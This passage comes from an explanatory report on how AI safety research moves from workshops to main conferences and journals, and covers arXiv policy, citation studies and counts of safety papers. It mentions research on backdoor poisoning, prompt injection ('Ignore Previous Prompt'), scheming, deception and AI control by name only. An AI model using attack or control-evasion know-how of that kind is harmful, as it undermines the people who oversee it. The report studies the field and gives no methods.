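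The conferences check that these papers are eligible but do not review them again. They accept every request until they run out of space, and ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026 each had room for 150 papers. To be eligible, a TMLR paper must have one of three certifications, including one that editors award specifically for this purpose, and must not extend an earlier conference paper. Presenting a poster does not put the paper in the conference's proceedings.

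NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 papers in its journal track for this December, of which 64 come from TMLR, 16 from JMLR and 8 from the Annals of Statistics. At least two of the TMLR papers are plainly about safety: one is about detecting training data poisoned to create a backdoor, and the other is about detecting malicious prompts. An author could therefore present a paper at a NeurIPS workshop and then at the main conference a year or two later, without main-track review. Someone tracing the paper would have to check the proceedings as well as the conference programme to avoid recording it as a main-track paper.

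It is hard to tell how many safety papers have gone from a workshop to TMLR. The journal does publish work on safety, and its *Accepted papers* for August 2026 include a study of how language models' safety fails when a prompt mixes languages. But the list does not include information about earlier workshop versions, and no case seems as well documented as *BadNets*.

### A journal for alignment research

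The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, began inviting selected authors to submit papers in late summer 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It is unclear whether it has done so or has published anything yet. Its founders argued in *An alignment journal coming soon* that existing venues serve foundational alignment research poorly. They intend to pay reviewers and have them write a summary of each paper for readers. The journal also plans to name the reviewers of accepted papers by default, according to *An alignment journal features and policies*.

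The journal's editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem, an impossibility result, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They also want more negative results. They will decline most benchmark papers without review, along with papers on attacks or defences that do not engage with theory, and interpretability papers that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

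These rules would exclude much of the work presented at safety workshops. Of the papers from the 2022 ML Safety Workshop, *The Reward Hypothesis is False* seems well suited to the journal, because its argument does not depend on any particular model. The editors would probably have rejected *Ignore Previous Prompt* and the first version of the Go paper because they present attacks without enough theory. They might also have rejected *Interpretability in the Wild*, which ICLR published. The journal could therefore be most useful to theorists, who have had fewer places to send their work than researchers who attack models or study their internals.

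The journal's policy on earlier versions is stricter than TMLR's. If a more limited version has been published at a workshop or conference, the journal expects the new paper to go into much greater depth and extend the results substantially. Adding proofs omitted from the earlier paper is not enough. The policy is unclear on whether a non-archival workshop paper counts as published, so an author who wants to submit one unchanged should ask the editors.

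### Conference tracks for arguments

Main tracks have usually had little room for papers whose whole contribution is an argument. In *Computer Science Venues Should Publish Position Papers*, Hertzmann (2023) complained that researchers mostly debated the direction of their field in depth at workshops, invitation-only meetings and dinners, where the rest of the field could not hear them. He proposed that conferences and journals create peer-reviewed tracks for position papers. ICML introduced one in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025. Neither track existed when the essay on aligning AI with individuals, organisations and countries appeared at the 2022 workshop.

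ICML and NeurIPS both publish accepted position papers in their proceedings, so these papers count as conference publications in a later-publication rate. But reviewers judge them by different criteria from main-track papers. ICML reviewers assess whether a paper makes a compelling case for a position that deserves more attention, even if they disagree with it. The title must begin with "Position:", and the main text must answer at least one credible opposing view. NeurIPS puts more weight on how well authors argue, and in 2026 it required them to explain why their paper belonged in this track and not another.

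Position-paper tracks do accept safety arguments. dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025) lists 73 position papers, and at least seven have titles about safety, alignment, robustness or existential risk. In one of them, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could gradually lose its influence to AI and that this is an existential risk. The list does not give the number of submissions, so it can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate. It also does not show which papers had been at a workshop, and no safety argument appears to have a documented path from a workshop to either track.

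NeurIPS's first position-paper track was much harder to get into than its main track. NeurIPS (2025) reports that the track received nearly 700 submissions, considered 496 after withdrawals and early rejections, and accepted 40. That is 8% of the papers considered, compared with 24.5% in the main track that year. The low acceptance rate is weak evidence about the quality of the submissions, because the organisers deliberately kept the track small to give each accepted paper more publicity. They acknowledged rejecting papers with high scores.

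Some authors also lost time because decisions came after the deadlines of other conferences. According to *What's new for the Position Paper Track at NeurIPS 2026* (2026), about 35% of the reviewers did not respond, and decisions were delayed while the organisers looked for replacements. The organisers had emailed authors to suggest that they prepare their papers for another venue before hearing the result. NeurIPS also suggested that certain partly technical papers might be better off at a workshop, which reverses the usual move from a workshop to a later venue.

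For 2026, the chairs planned to bring the track's dates and acceptance rate closer to those of the main track. They do not seem to have published a final acceptance figure.

### arXiv's rule on position papers and reviews

Until recently, position papers could reach readers without any of these venues, because arXiv would usually host them. On 31 October 2025, arXiv began to require proof that position papers and reviews in computer science had been accepted after peer review (Singh, 2025). Acceptance at a workshop is generally not enough.

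Suppose an author presents a position paper at a NeurIPS safety workshop in December 2026 and no other venue has accepted it. If ICML runs its position-paper track on the same timetable as its main track, the author can submit the paper in January 2027 and get a decision in early May. If ICML accepts it, the author can post it on arXiv nearly five months after the workshop. If ICML rejects it, the author can submit it to NeurIPS in May and will probably get a decision in late September, more than nine months after the workshop. If both reject it, the paper may never appear on arXiv, although under the old practice the author could have posted it before the workshop began.

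The author can still make the paper public on a forum or on a repository such as SSRN or PhilPapers, and the workshop may post it on OpenReview. The Alignment Journal normally requires a preprint but makes an exception for kinds of paper that the appropriate repository refuses, so a paper that can't be posted there until it has been accepted can still be submitted to the journal. However, the journal is unlikely to want a position essay without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

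NeurIPS excludes literature reviews from its position-paper track, but TMLR accepts surveys that draw new connections or suggest new problems, and acceptance there would meet arXiv's requirement. That requirement doesn't apply to ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology. An author whose argument rests on a real experiment may therefore be able to post the paper as research, which will surely tempt some authors to add a small experiment.

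The rule also changes how researchers can trace workshop papers. A computer science position paper could previously appear on arXiv without peer review, but if it was posted after October 2025, its presence there suggests that a conference or journal has accepted it. A position paper that was never published after its workshop may now have no arXiv page, so a study that starts from arXiv, as Lin and colleagues' did, would leave it out and make the later-publication rate look higher.

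arXiv introduced the rule because it could not cope with the number of submissions. Generative AI has made reviews and position papers very easy to produce, and many of the reviews were little more than annotated bibliographies, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Volunteers moderate arXiv, and they do not have time to check the quality of each paper in depth. arXiv also pointed out that it had never officially accepted these types of paper, and that moderators had let them in at their discretion.

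In a Hacker News discussion started by dw64 (2025), the commenter jruohonen called the change "a very weird move" and argued that specialist workshops now often review papers much better than large conferences do, because experts in a narrow field organise them. The commenter added that conference proceedings and journals have had plenty of fraud.

The objection has some merit in AI safety, where the people who know most about a question may all be at the same workshop. NeurIPS's trouble with missing reviewers also shows that large conferences do not guarantee careful reviewing. But the objection is one person's impression, and it is strongest for good workshops. Standards vary between workshops, and arXiv's volunteers would have to decide which to trust. If arXiv accepted them all, people mass-producing papers would only need to find the most lenient one. A list of approved workshops would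 be fairer to safety researchers, but somebody would have to maintain it.

The conferences that arXiv now relies on also have a problem with AI-generated papers. The 2026 position-paper track at NeurIPS received 969 submissions, many more than the year before. Some of the increase may come from authors who can no longer post on arXiv without an acceptance, although submissions to machine learning conferences were already growing. The track required people to write the papers themselves and use AI only for small changes such as copy-editing. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes how the chairs checked this with Pangram, a program that estimates which passages an AI wrote.

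Pangram flagged every passage in 28.2% of the submissions, compared with 8.2% in 2025. It did not do so for any of 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT existed. The chairs then repeated the test on shorter passages, to reduce the risk of penalizing a whole paper for a few sentences, and considered what authors had declared about their use of AI. They rejected 178 papers without review and asked authors for evidence that another 123 had followed the rules. These two groups made up 31% of all submissions. The chairs had tested Pangram on different kinds of AI editing with only ten text samples, so they may have misjudged some authors who had used AI heavily but responsibly.

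Authors who could appeal had to produce a version of the paper from before they used AI and show that the AI had not added any substantial ideas. A dated workshop draft could be useful evidence if the authors had written it themselves.

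## Whether later publication brings more citations

In the only study that seems to have compared citation rates, machine learning papers published only at a workshop gained citations more slowly than others. This doesn't show that publishing them at a main conference or in a journal would have brought more citations, because the papers that were published there may have been better to begin with.

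### What a citation count includes

A paper's citation count is the number of later works that list it among their references. The count measures attention as much as quality, since people cite papers they disagree with and papers that everyone else cites.

A paper's citation count depends on the database. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* used Semantic Scholar rather than OpenAlex, another large index, because Semantic Scholar indexes arXiv preprints directly. The choice matters for a paper like *Ignore Previous Prompt*, which has no main-track or journal version to index.

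Databases also differ in how they treat versions. Suppose 10 later papers cite the workshop version of a paper, 30 cite the arXiv version and 60 cite the conference version. A database that merges the versions shows 100 citations, while one that keeps them separate shows 10 for the workshop paper. Semantic Scholar tries to merge arXiv and conference versions, but a new title makes that harder. But a merged count may include many citations of results that weren't in the workshop paper. For example, people who cite the Go paper today are probably citing it for the attack that makes KataGo blunder, which wasn't yet in the workshop abstracts.

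Incomplete indexing can matter more than versions. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compares two collections of citation data for the same 123 papers, both cut off at 29 March 2026. In the earlier collection, 57% of the papers had no citations and the median was 0. In the later one, 8% had none and the median was 11. A workshop paper with no recorded citations may therefore have been cited several times.

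Older papers have also had longer to collect citations. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) adjusts for this by using citations per day online. Another option is to count each paper's citations over the same length of time, such as its first three years. Either way, the count should start when the paper first goes online, because a preprint can collect citations for months before a conference accepts it.

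Early posting is itself associated with more citations. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (2018) reports that computer science papers posted on arXiv before a leading conference accepted them had 65% more citations in the following calendar year than papers posted afterwards. The analysis controlled for the authors' influence, the venue and the time on arXiv, but not for paper quality, and authors may post their best work sooner.

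### Raff's study of papers that ended at a workshop

In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) examined whether researchers cite a paper more if others can reproduce its results. His data on machine learning papers also included each paper's venue type, so he could compare workshop papers with those from other venues.

For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He wrote the code himself, without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162. He classed each paper as a book, journal article, conference paper, workshop paper or technical report (a category that includes arXiv papers). He notes that many papers progress from technical report to workshop to conference to journal as they become more complete. If a paper had appeared at several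 stages, he used the version from the most complete venue, assuming it would be the most reproducible. A "workshop paper" in his data is therefore one that, as far as he knew, was not later published at a conference or in a journal.

His model predicts the citations a paper receives in each of its first ten years. In simplified form:

expected citations in year t = μ × g^max(t − s, 0)

log μ = b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

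Here μ is the paper's basic citation rate, g is the factor by which the rate grows or shrinks each year, and s is the number of years before that change begins. Each x is the value of a feature of the paper, such as 1 if it ended at a workshop and 0 if it didn't, and b is a constant. If the coefficient β for workshops were −0.5, a workshop paper would have about 61% of the citations of an otherwise similar paper, because e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61.

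Actual citation counts vary widely around such predictions. The usual Poisson model assumes that their variance equals their mean, but in data from other sciences Raff found a mean of 438 citations and a variance of 504,639. He used a negative binomial model, which allows the variance to be much larger, and added a separate chance of a year with no citations. With simpler models, he had reached conflicting conclusions about reproducibility from Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar citations, even though the two databases' yearly counts were highly correlated. For the machine learning papers he used Semantic Scholar, and the model explained about 31% of the variation.

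Raff found that papers whose final venue was a workshop had a lower citation rate. Journal articles, papers he could reproduce and papers with public code had higher rates. He found no relation between being a technical report and citation rate. He gives the sizes of these effects only in a chart.

The result for technical reports is surprising because, if papers lost citations simply because no conference had accepted them, those that stayed on arXiv should have lost citations too. Raff thought it worth studying whether readers think less of a paper whose final venue is a workshop. A reader might reasonably wonder why the authors never finished it, whereas an arXiv paper with no venue could still be under review.

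Another possible explanation is that workshop papers are often short and preliminary, and authors tend to expand the ones that go well. Those papers and their citations are then counted under conferences or journals in Raff's data. It's less likely that the remaining workshop papers were unsound, since the type of venue had no significant relation to whether Raff could reproduce a paper, though a reproducible paper may still not interest many people.

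The selection of papers is a bigger worry. Raff chose papers that interested him, often because he wanted to add their methods to JSAT, a machine learning library he had written. Many of the methods were already well known. A technical report he chose to implement was probably much better known than the average arXiv paper, which could hide a real disadvantage for technical reports. He acknowledges that this bias might account for the workshop result, and thinks it may explain the journal result, because machine learning researchers generally prefer conferences.

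His results may not apply to safety workshops. Every paper he studied had to propose a new algorithm or method, which excluded position papers, and his main interests included older techniques such as nearest neighbours and kernel methods. All the papers predate the 2022 ML Safety Workshop by at least five years.

### Why accepted papers would have more citations anyway

The raw difference in citations between accepted and rejected papers is large. *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025) gives a median of 12 citations for poster papers in ICLR's main track and 1 for rejected papers. The means are 121.6 and 23.7, and one rejected paper had 19,629 citations. These figures are rough because the analysis does not name its citation database and records missing counts as −1.

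*Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) discusses several reasons why selective conferences might have more highly cited papers. Reviewers may pick papers that would have been highly cited anywhere, and authors who expect few citations may submit to a less selective conference. A prestigious conference may also make a paper more visible and credible. Only this last effect comes from acceptance itself, so acceptance may bring a typical paper fewer than 11 additional citations.

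Reviewers seem able to pick out some of the papers that will do well. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. The rejected papers with the highest average scores later had more citations than a random selection of rejected papers. Acceptance at ICLR can't explain the difference, but the higher-scoring papers may have had more success elsewhere. Wang could verify later citations for only 69.8% of the eligible papers.

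Authors also know something about their papers that the acceptance decision doesn't reflect. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) used ICML 2023 authors' rankings of their own submissions. Among both accepted and rejected papers, those ranked highest received more citations over the next sixteen months than those ranked lowest.

This matters more for workshop papers, because the authors decide which ones to expand. A workshop might have 50 promising papers that would each get 20 citations whether or not they were later published, and 50 weaker ones that would each get 4. If the authors published 40 of the promising papers and 10 of the weaker ones, the published papers would average 16.8 citations and the others 7.2, even though publication had no effect on citations.

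The same problem applies to acceptance at the workshop itself. Economics has similar meetings, where authors present papers they hope to publish in journals later. *From Conference Submission to Publication and Citations* reports that papers accepted by one such conference, EARIE, had more citations once published. Acceptance may have helped those papers, or the organisers may just have chosen better papers.

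### Comparing papers near the acceptance threshold

A fairer comparison would use papers that a conference narrowly accepted and papers it narrowly rejected. These should be much more alike than accepted and rejected papers in general, and luck partly determines which ones are accepted. In a 2021 experiment like the one at NeurIPS 2014, one of two committees rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023).

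*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) comes closest to such a comparison. For each year from 2019 to 2025, it estimated the average score at which an ICLR paper had an even chance of acceptance, then selected the papers within half a standard deviation of that score. Of these 10,416 papers, ICLR accepted 4,922 and rejected 5,494. The study tracked both groups' later citations and where the rejected papers were eventually published.

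Ibrahim and colleagues were testing whether area chairs were biased, though, not measuring the effect of acceptance. If area chairs held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, both the accepted and the rejected papers by those authors should have been unusually good. The study found no reliable sign of this in citations or its other measures.

Their work also shows why simply comparing the two borderline groups would mislead. A paper at the bottom of the band had about a 12% chance of acceptance and one at the top about 86%, so the accepted papers still had better scores on average. At the same score, papers with no author from a leading institution were 3.4 percentage points less likely to be accepted if a preprint had already revealed who the authors were, but only 0.2 points less likely otherwise. Famous institutions may also bring a paper more citations, so some of the citation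 gap between accepted and rejected papers could come from the authors' reputation. Ibrahim and colleagues could match only about 72% of the rejected borderline papers to a later record.

Many papers that ICLR rejects later get into another conference. Even a perfect comparison of accepted and rejected papers at the threshold would therefore measure only how missing ICLR affects citations. That effect is probably smaller than the effect of never publishing beyond a workshop, which is what a workshop author wants to know.

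No study appears to have used this method to estimate how many citations main-track acceptance adds for safety workshop papers. ICLR would be the easiest place to try, because it publishes its rejected submissions. Researchers could find workshop papers that later received borderline scores there, then compare accepted and rejected papers with similar scores and authors. A single workshop would supply only a handful of these papers, so researchers would need to combine many workshops over several years.

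### Citations before and after publication

Another approach is to compare how quickly the same paper attracts citations before and after publication. Traag (2019), in *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations*, did this using 1,341,016 arXiv preprints, 54% of which had an identifiable published version. A journal can't influence citations of a preprint it has not yet published, so the early citations help show how much interest the paper would have attracted anyway.

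In Traag's model, a preprint attracts citations at a rate φ, and publication in a particular journal multiplies that rate by θ. The expected long-run number of citations is about m(e^(φθ) − 1), where m is a constant. The effect of θ compounds because a paper with more citations gets noticed more and so attracts still more. For physics papers published in Nature in 2016, he estimated that θ was between 6.0 and 9.9. By his calculation, a paper that received about 200 citations would have received fewer than 10 if it had stayed on arXiv.

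Journals with more citations per paper selected papers that would have been cited more anyway, and they also tended to increase a paper's citations more. This is the best evidence that a venue can itself bring citations, but it covers journals, mostly in physics and mathematics, and Traag counted only references in published articles. Machine learning researchers read and cite preprints heavily, so a main-track acceptance may add much less.

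Raff objects to Traag's Poisson model because Raff considers such models unsuitable for citations. This objection is weaker against Traag's model than against the simplest Poisson models, because Traag gives each paper its own rate and lets earlier citations lead to later ones, which allows far more variation.

Applying the method to workshop papers would raise a more serious difficulty. Traag thought peer review was unlikely to improve papers enough to affect their citations much, because preprints and published articles usually have very similar texts. A workshop paper can change far more before a conference accepts it. If the Go paper attracted citations faster after ICML published it, the stronger attack might be the reason.

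### A workshop paper with 7,407 citations

A workshop paper can attract many citations without a main-track version. The table uses counts from *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis*, dated 12 December 2025. The analysis lists only the three most cited papers from each conference year, so any other paper from that conference year has no more citations than the third.

| Paper | Where it ended | First online | Total citations | Citations per year |
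|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial examples in the physical world* | ICLR 2017 workshop track, then a book | July 2016 | 7,407 | About 785 |
| *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* | ICLR 2017 main track | November 2016 at the latest | At most 7,407 | At most about 815 |
| *Interpretability in the Wild* | ICLR 2023 main track | November 2022 | At most 1,881 | At most about 605 |

The upper limits assume that the analysis had citation counts for those two papers. The yearly figures assume that all its counts date from the day it gives, but some may be older.

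The first two papers are useful to compare because Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio wrote both, on closely related subjects, for the same conference. The workshop-track paper had at least as many citations as the main-track paper. People evidently found it despite its being in the workshop track, although they might have cited it even more if ICLR had accepted it for the main track.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* is in the table only because it was the third most cited paper from ICLR 2017, so it isn't evidence of how many citations workshop papers usually get. The analysis doesn't include citation counts for *Ignore Previous Prompt* or Brown and colleagues' *Adversarial Patch*, which are also unusually well known.

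## Whether workshops helped safety research enter the main conferences

The main tracks of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted a total of nine papers on AI safety in 2019 and 744 in 2025. Safety workshops ran during those years and may have contributed to this growth. But most of the growth came after language models became widespread, and most of it came from people with no visible tie to a safety organisation, so workshops probably explain only part of it.

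### The growth in safety papers

| Conference year | Papers on safety | Safety as a share of the total | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

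These figures come from a 2026 count in which a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used titles and abstracts to sort every accepted paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, or everything else.

A model given only the abstract can miss a paper that discusses safety only in the main text. It can also count a routine paper as safety research because its authors mention safety to make the work sound important. If more authors did this as safety became fashionable, the count would rise even if their research stayed the same.

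Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found nearly the same trend at ten conferences, where safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. The sharpest rise was again between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. Silva used a language model to screen 69,290 papers, then used a second model with longer instructions to recheck the candidates. The second check removed nearly a third of the 3,172 safety candidates because safety was only a minor topic in them.

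Silva also used a model from another family to repeat both stages on a sample of papers. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them as safety or ethics research. They agreed less on whether the concern was central to the paper (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though kappa tends to be low when most papers get the same label. Both counts relied on DeepSeek models, which may make the same mistakes, so the match between the counts is less reassuring than it would otherwise be.

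The definition of safety matters at least as much as the model's accuracy. Silva classifies attacks on image classifiers as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety research, so *Adversarial Patch* would probably not count as a safety paper, though a similar attack on a chatbot would. Some of the growth may come from researchers who already studied attacks and switched from image classifiers to language models. The early figures may also exclude much of the work covered by the older security workshops.

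### How workshops could have helped

A workshop can help most directly by improving papers before they go to a main track. The papers traced from the 2022 ML Safety Workshop show little sign of this. Of the five known to have been published later, three were already accepted or under review when the workshop met.

Workshops may have helped more by training reviewers. Main conferences can't review papers on a new subject well until they have enough reviewers who understand it, and workshops give people practice at reviewing. The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop asked for reviewers who had written a paper on the subject, and the workshop made another open call in 2026. That year 742 submissions went out for review. At three reviews each, they would have needed more than 2,200 reviews, many presumably from people who had seldom reviewed before.

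However, reviewers learn little if they leave the work to a chatbot. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, program chairs Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) ran the workshop's reviews through Pangram, the AI-text detector that NeurIPS used on its position papers. Pangram classified almost every review from 2024 as human-written. By 2026, it flagged 17% of reviews as entirely AI-generated and half as containing at least one AI-generated passage. The chairs also compared scores for 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had both a human-written review and an AI-generated one. The AI-generated reviews scored these papers 1.38 points higher on average. Nobody appears to have checked how many workshop reviewers went on to review for a main track.

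Workshops also make a subject familiar to reviewers. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, reports that more than 600 people attended the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025. Some of them almost certainly review for main tracks too, and they are less likely to find an interpretability paper strange after a day of hearing about the subject.

In language processing, a workshop on interpretability came before a main-conference track on it. Wiegreffe (2024), in a timeline of the field, dates the first BlackboxNLP workshop, on interpreting language-processing networks, to November 2018, and the first interpretability track at a main language-processing conference to July 2020. The workshop may have led conference organizers to add the track. But interest in interpretability was already growing between 2015 and 2017, according to the same timeline,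 and could have led to both.

Interpretability became the largest safety subject in the main tracks of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2023, before the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop was held at ICML in 2024. That workshop can't have opened the main tracks to the subject, although more general safety workshops had included interpretability papers earlier.

A workshop may exist because its subject is already popular at the main conference. Neu and Paquette (2026), the ICML workshop chairs, write in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they wanted a diverse range of topics that would excite the ICML community. At least 60 of the proposals they received had some variation of "agentic AI" in the title. An increase in safety workshops could therefore result from growing interest in safety in the main tracks, as well as contribute to it.

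### Larger conferences, language models and newcomers

The conferences' growth accounts for very little of the increase in safety papers. The conferences accepted about 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. If the share of safety papers had stayed at its 2019 level, they would have accepted about 41 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744.

The spread of language models is a much stronger alternative to the workshop explanation. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) extracted keywords from main-track papers at the ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, ACL (language processing) and CVPR (computer vision) conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" as a keyword, but the number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

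The three conferences accepted only 48 safety papers in 2022, but the number increased more than fifteenfold over the next three years. Chatbots probably help explain the increase, because anyone with a laptop could try to get one to give dangerous instructions and write up the results, and companies had products whose failures could embarrass them. If workshops had been the main cause, the number should have increased more steadily from the late 2010s, when workshops on reliability and attacks were already running.

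The 2022 ML Safety Workshop may have contributed to the rise in safety papers, since it met shortly before the rise began. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT nine days before the workshop, and ChatGPT reached far more researchers than a one-day online meeting did. Safety papers would very likely have become more common even without the workshop.

The growth of language-model research may not fully explain the rise in safety papers either. Between 2023 and 2025, language-model papers roughly quadrupled, while safety papers, which mostly study language models, increased about sevenfold. This comparison is rough because the two counts cover different sets of conferences. Workshops may explain some of the extra growth, but so may funding, public concern about AI, and authors learning to mention safety in their abstracts.

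The share of safety papers linked to a tracked safety organisation, training programme or funder also fell, from 5 of 9 (56%) in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. For the same 2026 count, a program searched each paper's first page and acknowledgments for the tracked names, and a language model checked the matches. The search missed another 45 safety papers from 2026 because their titles had changed before publication, which also makes workshop papers hard to trace.

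Most of the growth therefore came from outside the established safety community. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found something similar among the 20,690 people who published safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, only 22% of whom had more than one such paper. Many of the others may have only just started, but the low share of repeat authors suggests that the field did not train its members through years of workshops.

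The fall in the share of papers from staff of safety organisations and fellows of programmes such as MATS weakens the case for workshops, because these people are presumably the most likely to have started out at workshops. If workshops had been the main route into the main conference tracks, this group's share should have fallen less.

This doesn't refute the case that workshops helped, though, since people outside safety organisations attend them too. The Center for AI Safety offered prizes at the 2022 workshop partly to attract researchers who worked on other topics. A professor who switched from image recognition to safety after winning a prize would probably count as an outsider in 2026. The tracked group's output also grew from 5 papers to 150, and workshops may have helped with that. The 2019 percentage is also imprecise, because one paper more or less would change it by 11 points,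 and the search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations.

A better test would take safety submissions to ICLR, which makes rejected submissions public as well as accepted ones, and check whether any author had earlier presented at a safety workshop or reviewed for one. Researchers could then compare acceptance rates for submissions with and without such an author, allowing for the authors' previous publications. This would not fully separate the effect of workshops from the ambition of the people who attend them, but it would be much more informative than comparing two rising trends.

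### Which subjects reached the main tracks

The growth was very uneven across subjects. The table compares the 2026 count (three conferences, 2019 to mid-2026) with Silva's (ten conferences, 2020 to 2025).

| Subject | Three conferences | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) | 286 | 422 |
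| Scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks that people struggle to judge) | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control (keeping a system safe even if it tries to get round its safeguards) | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave for study) | 5 | 3 |
| AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally) | 2 | 1 |

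Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the modern history of interpretability to 2014 work on what the layers of an image-recognition network respond to. Between 2016 and 2019, language researchers published many studies testing whether grammatical information could be read from a network's internal activity. The online publication *Distill* carried influential work on visualising what networks had learned. Computer vision and language processing therefore already had people who could review interpretability papers, many of whom had no particular interest in safety.

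An interpretability paper also doesn't need a safety purpose to be counted. Silva's rules include any work that gives general insight into how models represent information or reason, even if it studies a toy model. Some of the 657 papers therefore belong to an older line of research that the safety community now also claims, and only some of the 657 can be credited to safety workshops.

The subjects that did well also suit the way main-track reviewers judge papers. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while only about 1% studied people. Researchers working on red-teaming or alignment training can report a score and show that a new method improves it, which is much harder to do for AI welfare.

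Both counts cover only accepted papers, and the number of submissions is unknown, so the counts don't show whether the main tracks turned down papers on control or AI welfare. The nine accepted papers on control could have come from a dozen submissions or from ninety. Authors may have preferred a forum, a company report or a workshop, and those who write on AI welfare may have sent their papers to philosophy journals.

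Some papers are counted under another heading because the models gave each paper only one main subject. A paper that trains a model to deceive people and then tests a way of catching it could fall under model organisms, deception, monitoring or control. The two counts clearly differ in how some papers are classified. Silva has far more papers on red-teaming and far fewer on adversarial robustness, but the two subjects together total 549 papers in one count and 584 in the other.

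Silva also excluded conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, a natural place to publish tests of dangerous capabilities. Recently named subjects will have few papers regardless of what reviewers think of them. ICLR's public rejections would again be the best source of evidence that reviewers dislike a subject.

### A workshop about as selective as its conference

Interpretability has become so popular that its workshop is now hard to get into. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026. The 2026 figure exceeds the total number of interpretability papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to mid-2026.

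Two acceptance rates have been reported for the 2026 workshop. One organiser gave about 800 submissions and under 200 acceptances, which is less than 25%, while another figure is 44%. Both could be right if the lower rate leaves out virtual posters. According to the program chairs' account, the venue had room for roughly 200 posters, and Arditi and colleagues accepted other good papers as virtual posters rather than reject them for lack of space. At a rate of 44%, the workshop would have accepted about 350 papers, about 150 of them as virtual posters. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the chairs' account doesn't include a total.

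ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661 main-track submissions that year, or 26.6%, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2026). A similar share of workshop submissions received a poster at the venue, but that does not mean a poster required an equally good paper.

An acceptance rate depends on which papers are submitted, and the workshop attracted many weak ones. The chairs rejected 59 before review for incomprehensible abstracts or blatantly fabricated references, and reviewers still complained about low-effort AI-generated papers among the rest. Single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and one person was first author of six. If 250 of the 801 submissions had no realistic chance, the 200 places at the venue would be enough for 36% of the rest. ICML's main track surely gets such submissions too, but nobody has published a comparable figure for it.

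The workshop also attracted some unusually strong papers, because its organisers welcomed work already accepted to the ICML main track. Such papers make the competition harder for everyone else, and each one shown at the venue may push a beginner's early result into the virtual session. The chairs do not say in their account how many such papers there were.

Workshops and main conferences also have different standards. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited both four-page and eight-page papers in 2024, and it again offered a short and a long format in 2025. A paper with an interesting observation and one good experiment might be enough for a workshop but fall well short of ICML's standards.

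A selective workshop is less useful as an easy first step. If the 44% acceptance rate is right, getting in was still easier than getting into ICML. Authors also received decisions five weeks after the deadline. But many of the extra places were virtual, and a virtual poster offers much less chance of meeting a future co-author. A student with a rough idea may now do better at a smaller workshop or on a forum.

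Selectivity also makes a workshop look more effective than it is. If a larger share of the 2026 papers than of the 2024 papers is later published, the workshop may have helped them more, or its reviewers may have had more good papers to choose from. Anyone comparing the two years would first have to remove the papers that ICML had already accepted, and would still not know which explanation was right.

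Arditi and colleagues point out that two more doublings would bring the workshop to about 3,200 submissions, close to the size of ICLR in 2022. Newcomers would then need smaller meetings for unfinished work, and such meetings are hard to start at a major conference. ICML received 247 workshop proposals for 2026, up from about 150 the year before, and had room for 44. Neu and Paquette thought about 70 of the proposals would have made great workshops.
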